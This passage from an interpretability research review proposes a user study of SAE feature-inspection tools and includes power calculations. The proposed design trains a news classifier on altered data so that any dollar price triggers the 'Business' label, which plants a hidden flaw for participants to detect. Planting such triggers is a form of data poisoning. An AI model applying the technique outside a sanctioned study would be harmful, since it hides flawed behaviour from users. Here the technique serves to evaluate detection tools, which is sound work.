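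According to Zhang, experiments are rare partly because analysts who explore a model freely may ask different questions and take different routes, which makes their results hard to compare. If researchers make everyone follow the same route, some will fail because the method is unfamiliar. Zhang suggests testing a system's core tools separately instead. This is a sensible way to improve a chart or a search box, but it may not reveal when an analyst reads every chart correctly and still groups the wrong units.

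### Which studies test summary-building

The studies cover different parts of the work of building and using a summary:

| Study | Parts it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | Searching, inspecting and testing features | Grouping features, and any check of the conclusions |
| SAEfarer | Ranking and inspecting features | Grouping features, and any check of the conclusions |
| PatchLens | Inspecting and changing internal states | Ranking, grouping and naming units |
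| Neural Transparency | Using a ready-made summary | Building the summary |
| Importance charts | Reading a ranking | Internal units |
| Saliency maps | Predicting a model's output | Internal units |
| Borowski and colleagues | Inspecting a unit and predicting its activity | Everything that involves several units |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | Inspecting and naming a unit, and predicting its activity | Everything that involves several units |

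ConceptViz and SAEfarer come closest to summary-building, but their evaluations rely on ratings and interviews. The studies that score people's answers each test only part of that work, and none measures whether people can write a correct summary of a model.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers can score a summary if they already know what is wrong with the model. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions, as the researchers had intended. But everyone saw the predictions before the explanations, there was no comparison group, and the flaw was obvious.

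A stronger version could use a news classifier like the one in SAEfarer. The researchers would alter its training data so that it learns to label any article that mentions a dollar price as "Business". They would confirm that adding a price to other articles changes the label, and that the classifier's overall accuracy looks normal. Without these checks, participants might search for a flaw that the model never learned, or one that anybody would notice.

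One randomly assigned group of participants would use the full tool, with a map, grouping and steering. The control group would get a plain ranked list of the same features, with the same scores and example texts. Both would have an hour to find out when the model fails and write a summary of at most five sentences. Because everything else is the same, a difference between the groups would show what the interactive parts add.

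The researchers would then take the tools away and ask each person to predict the model's label for 12 new articles. They should choose the articles so that the model mislabels half of them. A participant who ignored the model and named the right topic would score only 50%, while someone who had found the flaw could score close to 100%.

Several additions would make the result more useful:

- **Models without a planted flaw.** Some participants should get one, so that the researchers can count false alarms, which the zebra test with 19 engineers couldn't measure.
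- **A second reader.** Someone who has never seen the tool could make the same predictions using only the written summary. If the reader does much worse than the writer, the writer learned something that the summary doesn't convey.
- **A repair.** Each participant could choose 50 training articles to correct. The researchers would retrain the model and count the remaining errors, which would measure improvement directly.
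- **Several kinds of flaw.** A tool that finds a trigger as simple as a dollar sign might miss one that depends on an article's tone.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose people with the ranked list predict 60% of labels correctly, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75%. They use the usual 5% significance level, which limits false positives, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each person answers one question, the number per group is

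$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25\,]}{(0.75 - 0.60)^2} \approx 149$$

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two groups' answers. The formula gives about 150 people per group, or 300 in total.

Asking each person several questions reduces this number, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Someone who has found the flaw will get most questions right. If each person answers *m* questions, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the number becomes

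$$n_m = n \times \frac{1 + (m - 1)\rho}{m}$$

| Questions per person | People per group if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 43 | 60 | 94 |
| 12 | 20 | 40 | 81 |
| 24 | 14 | 35 | 78 |

The reliability that Lincroft and colleagues report for their 13-question quiz implies a correlation of about 0.19 between answers to different questions. At a correlation of 0.2, a study with 12 questions needs about 40 people per group. Doubling the number of questions reduces this by only five, and adding more can't reduce it below 30. The correlation might be higher for a planted flaw, since a person who finds the flaw can answer many of the questions, so a small pilot should measure it first.

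By these figures, the existing studies could have detected only large differences. If Li and colleagues had divided their 12 students into two groups and asked each student 12 questions, they could have reliably detected only a rise from 60% to more than 90%. The saliency-map study had 32 people in each group. Detecting its difference of 5.6 percentage points with 14 questions would take roughly 90 people per group even if each person's answers were unrelated, and about 310 if the answers had a correlation of 0.2. A significant difference found in a study this small is likely to be larger than the true one.

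More participants can't make up for testing only one model, because the tool might happen to suit that model's flaw. The researchers should use several models and account for differences between people, questions and models in their analysis. Lincroft and colleagues did this for people and questions. Measuring participants' knowledge of SAEs and feature maps beforehand, and balancing the groups accordingly, would also help.

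The study could add a third group that sees the model's predictions and errors but none of its internal units. If people using the ranked list did no better than this group, the features would be adding little. If they did better, but people using the full tool did no better than those using the list, the benefit would come from the ranking rather than the map and grouping. The third group would require at least 40 more people, and every group would need to be somewhat larger to allow for the additional comparisons.

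Participant payments for the basic study, with two groups of 40, would cost about $4,000 if each person received the $50 that Kerrigan and colleagues paid. Finding 80 people who know enough about SAEs would probably be harder. Researchers could recruit computer science students and train them for an hour, as long as they then also tested the tool with a few experienced analysts.
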